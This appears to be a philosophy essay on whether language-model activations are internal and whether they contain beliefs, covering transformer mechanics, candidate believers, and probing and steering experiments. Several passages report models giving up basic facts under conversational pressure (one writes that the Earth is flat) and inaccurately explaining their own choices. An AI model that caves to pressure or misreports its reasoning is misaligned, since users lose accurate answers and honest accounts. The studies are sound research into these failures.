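| Property | Could an exact duplicate lack it? | Does it depend on use or interpretation? |
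|---|---|---|
| Having a mass of 500 kg | No | No |
| Being someone's mother | Yes | No |
| Being attracted by the Earth | Yes | No |
| Being legal tender | Yes | Yes |

A property can depend on a relation without depending on observers. A woman is a mother because of her relation to her child. If lightning produced an exact duplicate of her, the duplicate would have no children. But nobody has to regard the woman as a mother for her to be one. Searle's own examples of things that do not depend on observers, in *Social Ontology* (2006), include gravitational attraction and the chemical bond, which both require more than one thing.

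A meaning can depend on interpretation even if duplicates share it. Suppose Anna pictures a balloon to remind herself to buy a present. The picture stands for buying a present only because she uses it that way. But if how she uses it depends only on how her mind works, any duplicate of her will use it the same way.

Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, complains that Searle gives "intrinsic" several meanings. Sometimes Searle means that lower-level properties determine a feature, and sometimes that we can define the feature in physical terms. Most often he means that it is real, as opposed to derived or merely "as if". None of these is the property of being shared by all duplicates, so we should be suspicious of the following argument:

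1. Beliefs have their meaning intrinsically.
2. Exact duplicates share whatever is intrinsic to them.
3. So exact duplicates share the meanings of their beliefs.

Premise 1 is plausible if "intrinsically" means "without depending on observers". Even Dennett's interpretationism conflicts with it less sharply than one might expect, because he holds that the patterns we interpret exist in people's behaviour whether or not anyone notices them. But premise 2 is true only if "intrinsic" has Lewis's sense, and the conclusion does not follow if the word has different meanings in the two premises.

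Burge accepts the first premise in Searle's sense but rejects the conclusion. He thinks that what the arthritis patient believes does not depend on how anyone chooses to interpret him. It depends partly on how other people use the word "arthritis", but none of them needs to have heard of the patient. Searle thinks that meanings are in the head, but he had to argue for that separately.

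## What are a language model's activations internal to?

Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude around large language models, which are programs that continue text. Some philosophers think these systems may have beliefs. An obvious place to look for those beliefs is in the system's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it processes a particular piece of text. Activations are inside something, but a conversation with a chatbot involves a network, several computers, a transcript and perhaps a named character, and what is inside one of these may be outside another.

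### From text to prediction

Most current language models are *transformers*, a kind of neural network. A neural network turns numbers into other numbers, largely by multiplying and adding, and its *weights* are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network is good at predicting the next piece of text. Suppose someone types "Michael Jordan plays". Roughly, this is what happens:

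1. The program splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. We can pretend that each word here is one token.
2. It looks up a *vector*, a list of numbers, for each token. At first "Jordan" gets the same vector whether the text is about a basketball player or a river.
3. The vectors pass through a series of layers. Each layer brings in information from earlier tokens, a step called *attention*, and then does a further calculation on each token separately. It adds the results to the token's vector, so every token has a running vector that changes from layer to layer.
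4. After the last layer, the network converts the running vector of the last token into a probability for every token on the list. "Basketball" should get a high one.
5. The program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process to get the next.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) uses a simplified version of this example to explain what the layers do. An attention step carries the information that the first word was "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". Later calculations at that position combine the two names and retrieve a fact the network learned in training, that this person plays basketball. Another attention step carries this fact to the position of "plays", where the network makes its prediction. Attention also helps the network interpret pronouns. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the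 class because it was easy", in which attention brings information about the class to the word "it".

For attention, each layer computes shorter vectors for every token, called keys and values. A value holds information that might be useful at later tokens, and its key works like a label. When the network reaches a later token, it computes a third kind of vector, a query, and compares it with all the earlier keys. It then draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best. Earlier keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the program saves them in a *cache* instead of recomputing them for each new token.

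Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. In each layer it saves 8 keys and 8 values per token, each a list of 128 numbers. For a prompt of 20 tokens, the cache contains 20 × 80 × 16 × 128 numbers, or about 3.3 million. The running vectors and intermediate results add many more, but the program can discard those once it has used them.

This model's weights, about 70 billion of them, stay the same from token to token and from user to user. The activations belong to one run, but if someone deletes the cache, the program can rebuild it by running the transcript through the network again. To do this, it needs both the transcript and the same weights. Picking each token usually involves some chance, but the transcript records which tokens the program picked, so the cache can still be rebuilt.

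### Copies, transplants and edits

If two computers run copies of a network with the same weights on the same text, their activations will match except for small rounding differences. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last few. Beckmann and Butlin think these differences are probably too small to change what the activations represent. The differences could still change which of two almost equally likely tokens the network picks, and from then on the two texts would differ.

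Beckmann and Butlin point out that keys and values are useful only to the model that computed them. When a chatbot switches to another model mid-conversation, the new model can't use the old cache and has to build its own from the transcript. So a vector that leads one network to predict "basketball" would probably do nothing intelligible if we copied it into another.

The duplicate test applies to physical things, so we treat the vector as the pattern of electrical charges that stores it. An exact copy of that pattern could be in a network where it had no such role, just as an exact copy of a clock's gear could lie in a drawer. The role is therefore extrinsic to the vector. But *containing a vector with that role* may be intrinsic to the running network, because any duplicate of the whole network at that moment would contain one too.

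The role matters because, according to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation have largely converged on two conditions. A state must carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information. The transplanted vector fails the second condition. Theories like Dretske's and Millikan's also require a function that comes from the state's history, which for a network could be its training. On these theories, a network that got the same weights by chance would have the same activations in the same roles, but they would represent nothing, like Swampman's brain states.

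An experiment with Claude suggests that a model's activations are more than the text in another form, even though the program can rebuild them from the text. Jack Lindsey and colleagues found in 2025 that when Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", something representing "rabbit" became active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin ask what would happen if another model took over after "His hunger". It would have the words so far but not Claude's plan to end on "rabbit", and it might end the line with "habit".

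Beckmann and Butlin also changed the cache without changing the text. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which the chatbot gradually comes to present itself as a conscious being. They then shifted the cached keys and values for the chatbot's own earlier words by about 15% along a direction associated with the ordinary helpful assistant. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original cache and a "language model" with the edited one. The experiment was small and preliminary, but the transcript was the same in both conditions, so the stored activations must have caused the difference.

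### Where would a standing belief be?

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a neural network would have its occurrent attitudes in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights. The basketball example fits this well: while nobody is asking about Michael Jordan, none of the network's activations concern him, but its weights make it likely to retrieve his sport when his name comes up. Kai's belief about snails is likewise dispositional while Kai is asleep.

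However, not everything stored in the weights could be a belief. A network trained on internet text has presumably stored a lot about flat-Earth theory, and can write as a flat-earther or as an astronomer. People also remember theories they reject, and we can tell which ones they believe by what they rely on when they reason and act. But what a network relies on varies with the context. Beckmann and Butlin describe a trained model as containing many lines of inference, some possibly contradictory, and argue that a few directions in its activations determine which it follows. If so, the weights may not determine what is believed until the model has text to process.

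Chalmers's suggestion also doesn't cover what a chatbot picks up during a conversation. Suppose Anna mentions that she keeps snails, then spends twenty minutes asking about her tax return. When she then asks what to do with some old lettuce, the chatbot suggests giving it to the snails. The weights have not changed, so they can't contain anything about Anna's pets. Her remark is in the transcript, and its keys and values are in the cache, where they may have had little effect until she asked about the lettuce. If the chatbot had a standing belief about the snails during the talk about tax, the vehicle of that belief was among the activations, so we cannot assume that everything in the activations is occurrent.

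### Which thing would be the believer?

We can't tell whether a belief is intrinsic to the believer until we know what the believer is. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around the model, a running instance of it, or the persona it adopts. Suppose that three machines in different cities each produce one of the replies to Anna. The main candidates divide things up as follows:

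| Candidate | Inside the believer | Outside the believer | Number of believers talking to Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, as its weights define it | What it learned in training | Anna's remarks and all activations | One, the same as in every other conversation |
| A running copy on one machine | The weights, and the activations for every conversation on that machine | Activations on other machines | Three |
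| The thread, a series of runs that continue one conversation | The history of Anna's conversation and the activations for it | Other conversations on the same machines | One |
| The character Anna seems to be talking to | The beliefs and desires that best explain its replies | Any particular machine | One |
| An agent that keeps its memories in a text file | The file, and the runs of the network that use it | Other agents that use the same network | One, if all three machines use the same file |

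Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate for the believer. He objects that a model is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that it behaves too differently in different contexts to have a coherent set of beliefs. If the believer were instead a running copy on one machine, its beliefs would often come from many strangers' conversations, because operators often process many conversations on a machine at once. It would also drop out of Anna's conversation as soon as her next message went to a machine in another city.

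Chalmers prefers the thread, in which each run inherits the conversation history from the previous run. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on many machines around the world, even though the customer has only one cart. In the abstract of his Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he calls the things we talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

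A system has a *quasi-belief* that Anna keeps snails if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes this. Interpretationists think believing is nothing more than this, but Chalmers introduces the term so that he doesn't have to say whether they are right. By his definition, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the layout of the flat, and Block's look-up machine would have them too. So we can't tell from a chatbot's having quasi-beliefs whether any of its activations are beliefs.

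When a chatbot switches models, Chalmers counts a single thread, but Beckmann and Butlin think one mind takes the place of another, because the new model replaces all the old representations at once. Apart from characters, their preferred candidate for the mind is the *virtual instance*, which is one model's part in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on.

Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that none of these candidates gives us a lasting believer. He writes that each step in a conversation is a separate event, and one may take place in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas. He thinks only the text connects them, so the user is under a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that he has overlooked the cache. By their count, Llama 3 70B has 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens when it processes the 101st token of a conversation, each carrying 128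 numbers.

This is a good reply as long as the conversation stays on one machine. But storing and sending a cache takes a lot of memory and bandwidth, so when a conversation moves, the new machine usually rebuilds the cache from the transcript. Birch is then right that the first machine passes on only text. Beckmann and Butlin allow that we could describe this either as a new believer that starts by processing its predecessor's history, or as a single believer whose states the new machine has reconstructed.

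We can't use the duplicate test to choose between these descriptions. The activations on the second machine match those on the first, apart from rounding, so an internalist has a reason to attribute the same beliefs to both. But two people can have all the same beliefs, so matching beliefs don't establish that there is only one believer.

### Characters in a conversation

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, think Birch looks for the believer in the wrong place. They focus on the characters that networks play, such as a helpful assistant or a villain. Birch regards a lasting character as something users project onto the conversation. Keeling and Street argue that such a character can be real without being inside the network, because it emerges from the conversation as the user and the network model each other.

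They compare this with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict what the Queen will do from her desire to keep order at court, so an interpretationist might think that the Queen has a mind. But we can predict the game equally well from what Roberta wants and how she imagines the Queen, and this still works when the players stop to argue about the rules. This explanation also requires only two minds instead of four.

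Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's network has no coherent psychology of its own behind the characters it plays, so the character's beliefs and desires give us the best way to predict its replies. They also argue that the user isn't just making the character up, as Chuck does in the film *Cast Away* when he befriends a volleyball called Wilson. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two men would have no reason to agree about what Wilson would do next. But if two users disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request, they can make the request and see.

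Keeling and Street conclude that characters plausibly have beliefs if interpretationism is true, but they don't try to show that it is. On their view, it doesn't matter how many machines are involved. They compare a character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men take on in turn. If the weights could produce a character but no conversation has brought it out, they call it only a potential mind.

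The comparison with Wilson answers the charge of projection well, but it doesn't show that the character depends on the user in any deep way. If someone who neither knew nor cared what Anna meant had typed the same words, the same network would have had the same text to respond to, and we would attribute the same beliefs to the character. Keeling and Street themselves say that the text and the network's dispositions fully determine the character's psychology, at least when the networks involved are functional duplicates. So Anna contributes to the character only through what she types, and everything else about her is external to it. The cache experiment also suggests that what the character says depends on the network's stored activations.

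Another difficulty is that characters can change mid-conversation. Beckmann and Butlin consider the view that a mind lasts only as long as a stable character does. On this view, a new believer appears when the assistant turns into a character that claims to be conscious. They admit that the view has a drawback, because the new believer would start with access to everything in the cache, including states formed while the old one was active. Keeling and Street think that a character can survive gradual change, as a person does between childhood and old age, but that a prompt that suddenly transforms it may replace it with another character.

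### Agents that keep their memories as text

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) discusses *language agents*, programs that use a language model to make and carry out plans. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each inhabitant has a file called a memory stream, where the program records what the inhabitant observes in ordinary English sentences. The language model rates how important these memories are, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for each day, which is also stored in the file. One inhabitant, who started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited other residents and asked what they would like to do there.

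According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the best candidate for an agent's belief is the state of having a sentence expressing its content in the agent's memory stream. They argue that this meets Fodor's requirements because the sentence has content and helps to cause the agent's actions. On this view, the agents' language of thought is English.

On this account, activations are part of how the agent thinks, but its standing beliefs are in the file. The file is outside the network but part of the agent, much as Otto's notebook is, for Clark and Chalmers, part of Otto despite being outside his body. The file is also less tied to a particular network than a cache is, because a replacement language model could read the file but couldn't use the old cache. Adams and Aizawa would object, as they did to the notebook, that the file's sentences have only derived meaning.

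The account also seems to leave out some of what an agent takes for granted. An inhabitant who tells the neighbours when a party starts acts as though guests need to know the time to come, but its memory stream probably contains no sentence to that effect. The language model presumably learned this in training. If we count it among the inhabitant's beliefs, some of its beliefs depend on the weights, which are the same for everyone in Smallville.

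## Have experiments found beliefs in activations?

Anyone can read the English sentences in an agent's memory file, but the activations of the network behind the agent are long lists of numbers. We can't tell by looking at them which statements, if any, the network treats as true. Researchers therefore train *probes*, small classifiers that take activations as input and predict something about the text the network is processing.

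### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know whether a network's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe the usual method:

1. Collect many statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", and label each one 1 for true or 0 for false.
2. Run each statement through the network and save the running vector of its last word at a fairly late layer. Attention carries information only forwards, so the vectors of earlier words can't reflect the whole statement.
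3. Give the probe these vectors, but not the statements, and adjust it until its outputs are close to the labels.
4. Test it on new statements, preferably about a different subject.

The simplest kind is a *linear* probe. It multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed amount, adds up the results, and classifies the statement as true if the total is high enough. In effect, this amounts to finding a *direction*. If each vector had only two numbers, we could plot them as dots on paper, and the probe would succeed if we could draw an arrow with most of the true statements towards its tip and most of the false ones towards its tail. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but the idea is the same.

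If a probe works on new statements, the activations contain information that correlates with truth. But the network itself may not compute which statements are true, because a complicated probe could do part of that computation. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict the answer DeepSeek-R1 would eventually give to exam questions. A linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, and a more flexible one 87.98%. To check whether the flexible probe was learning the task on its own, the researchers trained an identical probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. This rules out some errors, but a flexible probe could pass the check and still combine pieces of information that the network never combines.

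A successful probe also doesn't show that the network *uses* the information, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out. A tree's rings record its age, but the tree doesn't use this record. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers *steer* it by shifting its activations along the direction the probe found, then check whether its output changes accordingly.

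### The trouble with "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell tried this method in 2023 on 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They trained probes on five of the subjects and tested them on the sixth, where they performed well. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta, and their probes classified 81–83% of the scientific statements correctly.

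Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated scientific statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes were right only 37–41% of the time, which is worse than guessing, since about half the statements were true. They then trained new probes on the affirmative versions of the test statements and on negated statements about companies, but these were still right only 53–60% of the time, so the probes weren't detecting a general marker of truth.

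In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels. It looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive probabilities that add up to one, as they should if the direction tracks truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was fragile too. Many properties other than truth also meet this condition. For example, a probe that tracked what most Westerners believe would also classify "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is not flat" in opposite ways.

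Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had more success. They found that in large enough models, true and false statements separate clearly along a direction, and that shifting activations along it can make a model treat a true statement as false. But the direction for affirmative statements about cities differed from the direction for negated ones. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Bürger and colleagues accounted for such results with two directions. One tracks truth in general, and the other reverses when a statement contains a negation:

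| Statement | Truth value | General direction | Direction that reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | + | + |
| Paris is in Japan | False | − | − |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | False | − | + |

Both directions separate true from false affirmative statements in the same way, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish the two directions. If it relies mainly on the direction that reverses for negated statements, it will misclassify most of them, which would explain why some probes did worse than chance. A classifier given both directions can pick out the general one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier of this kind reached 94% accuracy on unambiguous statements, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. That layer is early enough to suggest that a model that gives a wrong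 answer sometimes had the information to give the right one.

### Four conditions for a belief

The early failures suggested that accuracy on a list of facts was too weak a test. The same two authors set out four conditions in a later paper. According to Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, a representation is more like a belief the better it meets them:

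- *Accuracy.* The representation should usually be correct about things we expect the model to know. We can test this with settled facts, but not with claims such as "humans have free will".
- *Coherence.* Its verdicts should fit together. We can compare its verdicts on a statement, its negation and its paraphrases, and on longer statements that contain it. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup".
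- *Uniformity.* We should be able to read it in the same way whatever the subject. We can train a probe on the locations of cities and test it on the sizes of numbers.
- *Use.* The model should rely on it when producing text. We can change the representation and see whether the model's answers get worse in the way we would expect.

Suppose someone about to go out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Normally it recommends the umbrella. We then steer its activations to represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

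It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation when the representation is of a belief than when it is of grammar. If we change a model's representation of the word "people" from plural to singular, it should become more likely to continue with "is" than with "are". But the effect of changing a belief depends on other facts about the model, such as whether it is honest. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with more true beliefs, though they would write different things.

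Some of these conditions have more to do with belief than others. A person whose parents had lied about everything would still have beliefs, so accuracy can't be part of what a belief is. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the model's beliefs be reasonable given its training, but decided that this would be too hard to test. They also require accuracy because they want true beliefs to help explain why the model performs well. They admit that they include uniformity because it is useful to researchers. A model that represented truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense. The lack of uniformity would make them hard to find, but it wouldn't give us much reason to think there were none.

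In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four conditions. They trained linear probes on running vectors and on the outputs of single *attention heads*, the units that work in parallel within each attention step. In large models, the activations strongly distinguished true statements from false ones. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behavior. Training probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were especially good for single attention heads.

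Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence. They measured it with calibrated probes, whose outputs should work as probabilities, and by applying probes to datasets other than their training data. This is the weakest part of the case for belief, because outputs that often conflict don't amount to a view of the world. But people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, and probes are imperfect instruments. If a probe gives conflicting outputs for two paraphrases, the network may represent them inconsistently, or the probe may have misclassified one of them.

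### When the model is wrong

When a model is right, what is true and what the model takes to be true are the same, so we can't tell from a probe's accuracy which of them it detects. To tell them apart, we need cases where the model is mistaken.

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), researchers trained probes to predict whether statements were correct, then applied them while a model was giving answers. The probes couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, but they were much better at predicting whether the model would retract its answer. The model tended to retract answers that the probes classed as false and to stand by those they classed as true, and steering experiments showed that the link was causal. So the probes seem to have found something closer to belief than to truth, since a false belief seems true to the person who has it.

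The same study found that these states could contradict what the model had stored. A model might treat an answer as correct while writing it, but reject that answer when asked a separate question to check it. The researchers call such states "momentary" beliefs. People have lapses like this too, but we usually distinguish what someone thinks for a moment from what they believe.

### Paris against New York

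In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used conflicts between a model's stored knowledge and what a user has just written to study how the model reaches an answer. They were testing for one of a list of proposed indicators of consciousness, which requires that a system form beliefs and act on them, but they did not claim to test for consciousness itself.

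They define a belief as a representation that arises in response to an input and guides what the model does. To measure how strongly a model represents Paris while it thinks about the capital of France, they proceed roughly as follows:

1. They save the model's activations at many layers and positions while it reasons.
2. They start a separate run of the same model with the text "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and replace the activation for "x" with one of the saved ones.
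3. They let the model continue, and check whether the word "Paris" appears.
4. They repeat this for the other saved activations. The *belief dominance* of Paris is the proportion of them from which they can get "Paris" in this way.

If "Paris" turns up for 60 out of 100 activations and "New York" for 15, the difference in dominance is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. A negative difference would mean that New York was dominant. The following table gives the median difference over 300 factual questions, with the capital of France as the example:

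| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| New York is a city | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The capital of France is New York | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The same claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same claim, from *Encyclopedia Britannica* | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The same claim, and an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
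| The same claim, and an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The claim that New York is the capital had a much larger effect than a mere mention of New York, and it had more effect when it came from a better source. The scores also predicted the models' final answers. To see whether the representations caused the answers, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took an activation that encoded the answer a model had not chosen, and repeatedly added it while the model was reasoning. This moved the model's preference between the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7–85.4% of cases, depending on the model and the task, when chance would give 50%. (A case counted as a success if the preference shifted at all, even if the answer stayed the same.)

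This is good evidence that the representations guide the models' answers, but it is less clear that they are beliefs. To believe that Paris is the capital of France, a model needs more than a prominent representation of Paris. A tourist can keep thinking about New York without believing anything false about it. The researchers reduce this problem by averaging over a stretch of reasoning, so a passing mention has little effect. They also acknowledge that what they call a belief need not be something the model holds to be true.

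### Belief or acceptance?

People often act on things they don't believe. Suppose Anna is planning a garden party. She thinks it will probably stay dry, but rain would ruin the day, so she takes it for granted that it will rain and hires a marquee. Michael Bratman calls this attitude *acceptance*.

Friedman and Duede argue that probes can't show whether a model believes something or merely accepts it. Acceptance, like belief, guides behaviour, can concern any subject, and has to be fairly coherent. If Anna hired a marquee because she accepted that it would rain, she would be muddled to arrange for the lawn to be watered as well. So a state of acceptance could do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. The difference shows only when circumstances change, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. If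 marquees cost ten times as much, Anna might stop planning for rain without changing her mind about the weather.

Friedman and Duede are right that a probe trained on a list of labelled facts can't detect this difference. But researchers could apply the same probe while varying the evidence and the stakes separately. Friedman and Duede reply that designing the data for such a test would be a research task in itself.

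In the experiment on Paris and New York, changing the source from Reddit to *Britannica*, which alters the evidence, moved Gemma's score by 0.18. Changing the instruction about whom to trust, which provides no evidence about France, moved it by 0.48. In Llama the figures were 0.07 and 0.14. This suggests that the scores partly measure acceptance. It isn't conclusive, because a model told to treat the user as authoritative might infer that the user is well informed.

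Friedman and Duede also worry that researchers may find the concepts they expect. On lists of ordinary facts, "true" and "widely believed by experts" apply to nearly the same statements, so a probe trained to find one may have found the other. In work on a network that plays the board game Othello, the results depended heavily on whether researchers classified features of the game by colour or by player. Friedman and Duede conclude that we can't understand what a model believes without observing its behaviour in many different settings.

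### Predicting behaviour from one number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, study behaviour without looking at activations. They ask whether a single number, which they interpret as a model's degree of belief, is enough to predict its answers to many questions about the same case.

They tested nine models in three domains: deciding whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, judging whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each domain had 500 cases, and each model answered 16 questions about each case. Three questions asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision.

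The stakes varied across many of the decisions. Suppose a model is 60% confident that a player is the werewolf, and a bet wins 2 points if this is right and loses 1 point if it is wrong. The expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points, so the model should accept. In general, a bet that wins *r* points or loses 1 is worth accepting when the probability of winning is above 1/(*r* + 1), which is one third here. Smolin and Wilder also presented the same choice by telling the model to act above a given probability, or by saying that missing a real case was *r* times as bad as a false alarm.

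With enough freedom, a single number could encode any pattern of answers, so they restrict how it can affect a decision:

logit(probability of "yes") = *a* + *b* × logit(*z*)

Here *z* is the degree of belief, between 0 and 1, and logit(*z*) is the natural logarithm of *z*/(1 − *z*), which puts a probability on a scale with no upper or lower limit. The numbers *a* and *b* are fixed for each question, and *b* is positive. The formula therefore allows a model to be cautious or bold, but the model must become more likely to say yes as *z* rises.

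This worked well for the most capable models. Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* from one group of answers and used it to predict the others. The predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. They remained accurate for a kind of question or a domain the method had not learned from. In the best models, the answer to one simple question about probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers together. Weaker models were much less predictable and often needed more confidence to act when the choice was presented as a bet.

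These results partly answer the worry about acceptance. The payoffs in the bets ranged from 2 to 1 to 19 to 1, and the same number helped predict the decisions throughout. If the models had merely accepted claims, we would expect that number to change with the stakes, as Anna's planning does. But the prompts stated the stakes explicitly, which made them easier to separate from the evidence than they are in ordinary life.

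A hospital's risk calculator would also pass part of this test, which is a further reason for doubt. It computes one probability and compares it with whatever threshold the doctor sets, but few people would say it believes that the patient is ill. Unlike the calculator, the models cover three unrelated domains and work from descriptions in ordinary language. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

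A model may choose consistently but explain its choices inaccurately. When models choose between options with several attributes, the attribute they report as most important is often not the one that best explains their choices. This is a problem for discovering a model's beliefs by asking about them, though people also misjudge their own reasons.

### Beliefs that change with the conversation

Smolin and Wilder's predictions mostly concern separate questions, each in a fresh context, but they also tested what happens when a model reasons before answering. For each of 30 cases in each domain, they had two models produce several different pieces of reasoning, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So two runs of one model with the same information can arrive at different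 degrees of belief. This need not count against the model having beliefs, since a person who thought a matter through twice might also reach two different conclusions.

According to *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026), models can give the same correct answer to a question every time and still get it wrong after a little distracting context. Correct answers were more stable when the model also answered related questions consistently. Training models to answer more consistently in different contexts reduced this brittleness by about 30% for less common knowledge.

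In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of claims that hardly anyone doubts: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that people landed on the Moon, that evolution happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They chose these as possible *core* beliefs, on which many others depend. Someone who gave up 2 + 2 = 4, for instance, could no longer rely on counting or measurement.

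Each conversation had 20 turns, and in each turn the user tried a different strategy without offering evidence against the particular fact. In some turns, the user appealed to friendship or said that partners need shared beliefs. In others, the user argued that a model has no real knowledge, only patterns from its training data, or exploited something the model had already conceded. The researchers held each conversation five times, with eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026.

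All the models eventually gave way, the older ones typically within three to eight turns. The newer models were better at resisting appeals to friendship, but not arguments about their own knowledge. They would concede that their confidence merely reflected their training, including their confidence in the fact in question, and then withdraw the claim. Sokol and colleagues point out that none of the models kept the belief while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument. Most people do this when they can't refute a sceptic who questions whether they have hands.

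The test was strict. A model failed at a given turn if it gave way in even one of the five conversations, and suspending judgement counted as giving way. The researchers did not test people on the same conversations, so we don't know how well people would do.

The models may also have been pretending. When a user asked one of them to be vulnerable and take a risk "just between us", it agreed and wrote that the Earth is flat. This looks more like role-play than a change of mind. Sokol and colleagues excluded explicitly hypothetical replies, but they acknowledge that they couldn't exclude unannounced pretence. They suggest using probes when a model gives in. If the activations still marked "the Earth is flat" as false, we would have some reason to think the model was pretending.

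Even then, we would have to decide whose belief we had found. Sokol and colleagues mention work by Zhu and others in which simple classifiers could detect the beliefs a model attributes to different characters in a story. A network can therefore represent the Earth as round while representing a character as thinking it is flat. If the believer is the character, as Keeling and Street suggest, then a flat-earther played by the network may really believe the Earth is flat, even if the network's activations represent that claim as false.

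Human beliefs may also be less stable than the contrast with acceptance implies. Friedman and Duede mention the view that a person's beliefs are *fragmented*, so that different contexts bring out different ones. Someone might book a train for Tuesday's meeting while telling a colleague that the meeting is on Wednesday. If such a person has beliefs, context-dependent answers alone don't show that a model lacks them. Still, few people are so fragmented that twenty remarks from a stranger could change their beliefs about arithmetic.

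### Which theories would these results satisfy?

*Representationalists* should be most interested in the truth directions. A vector that carries information about a statement and marks it as true by its position along a direction is a little like a sentence in Fodor's belief box. Mendozza and Søgaard's steering results suggest that the mark affects what the network does. But in these experiments, researchers present a statement and read from the activations whether the network marks it as true. At most, that would reveal an occurrent belief, and a representationalist would want to find standing beliefs too.

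Dretske and Millikan would add that the direction must have the *function* of tracking truth. Murray Shanahan has objected that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's goal doesn't settle how it achieves the goal. For example, natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people track the truth about many things. If tracking the truth helped a network predict text, its training could have given the direction that function.

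For *functionalists*, the answer depends on what they think a state must do to count as a belief. Mendozza and Søgaard think their results fit a minimal functionalism, and the experiment on Paris and New York would also support a theory that requires only an internal state that responds to inputs and guides answers. A more demanding functionalist will say that beliefs must combine with desires, and none of these experiments establishes that the models want anything. Smolin and Wilder come closest to establishing this, but they supplied the payoffs themselves.

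Interpretationists don't need probes to decide whether a model has beliefs. If Smolin and Wilder can predict a model's decisions by treating it as having a degree of belief, they have already shown most of what Dennett requires, at least for those decisions. Block's look-up machine could pass the same test if its programmers had filled in the table consistently, so anyone persuaded by his example will also want evidence about the activations.

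Traditional dispositionalists could accept the same evidence, but they would have to weigh it against how easily users talked models out of their answers. Conscious experiences also count in Schwitzgebel's version of dispositionalism, and none of the experiments tested for them.

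## Does calling activations internal mislead?

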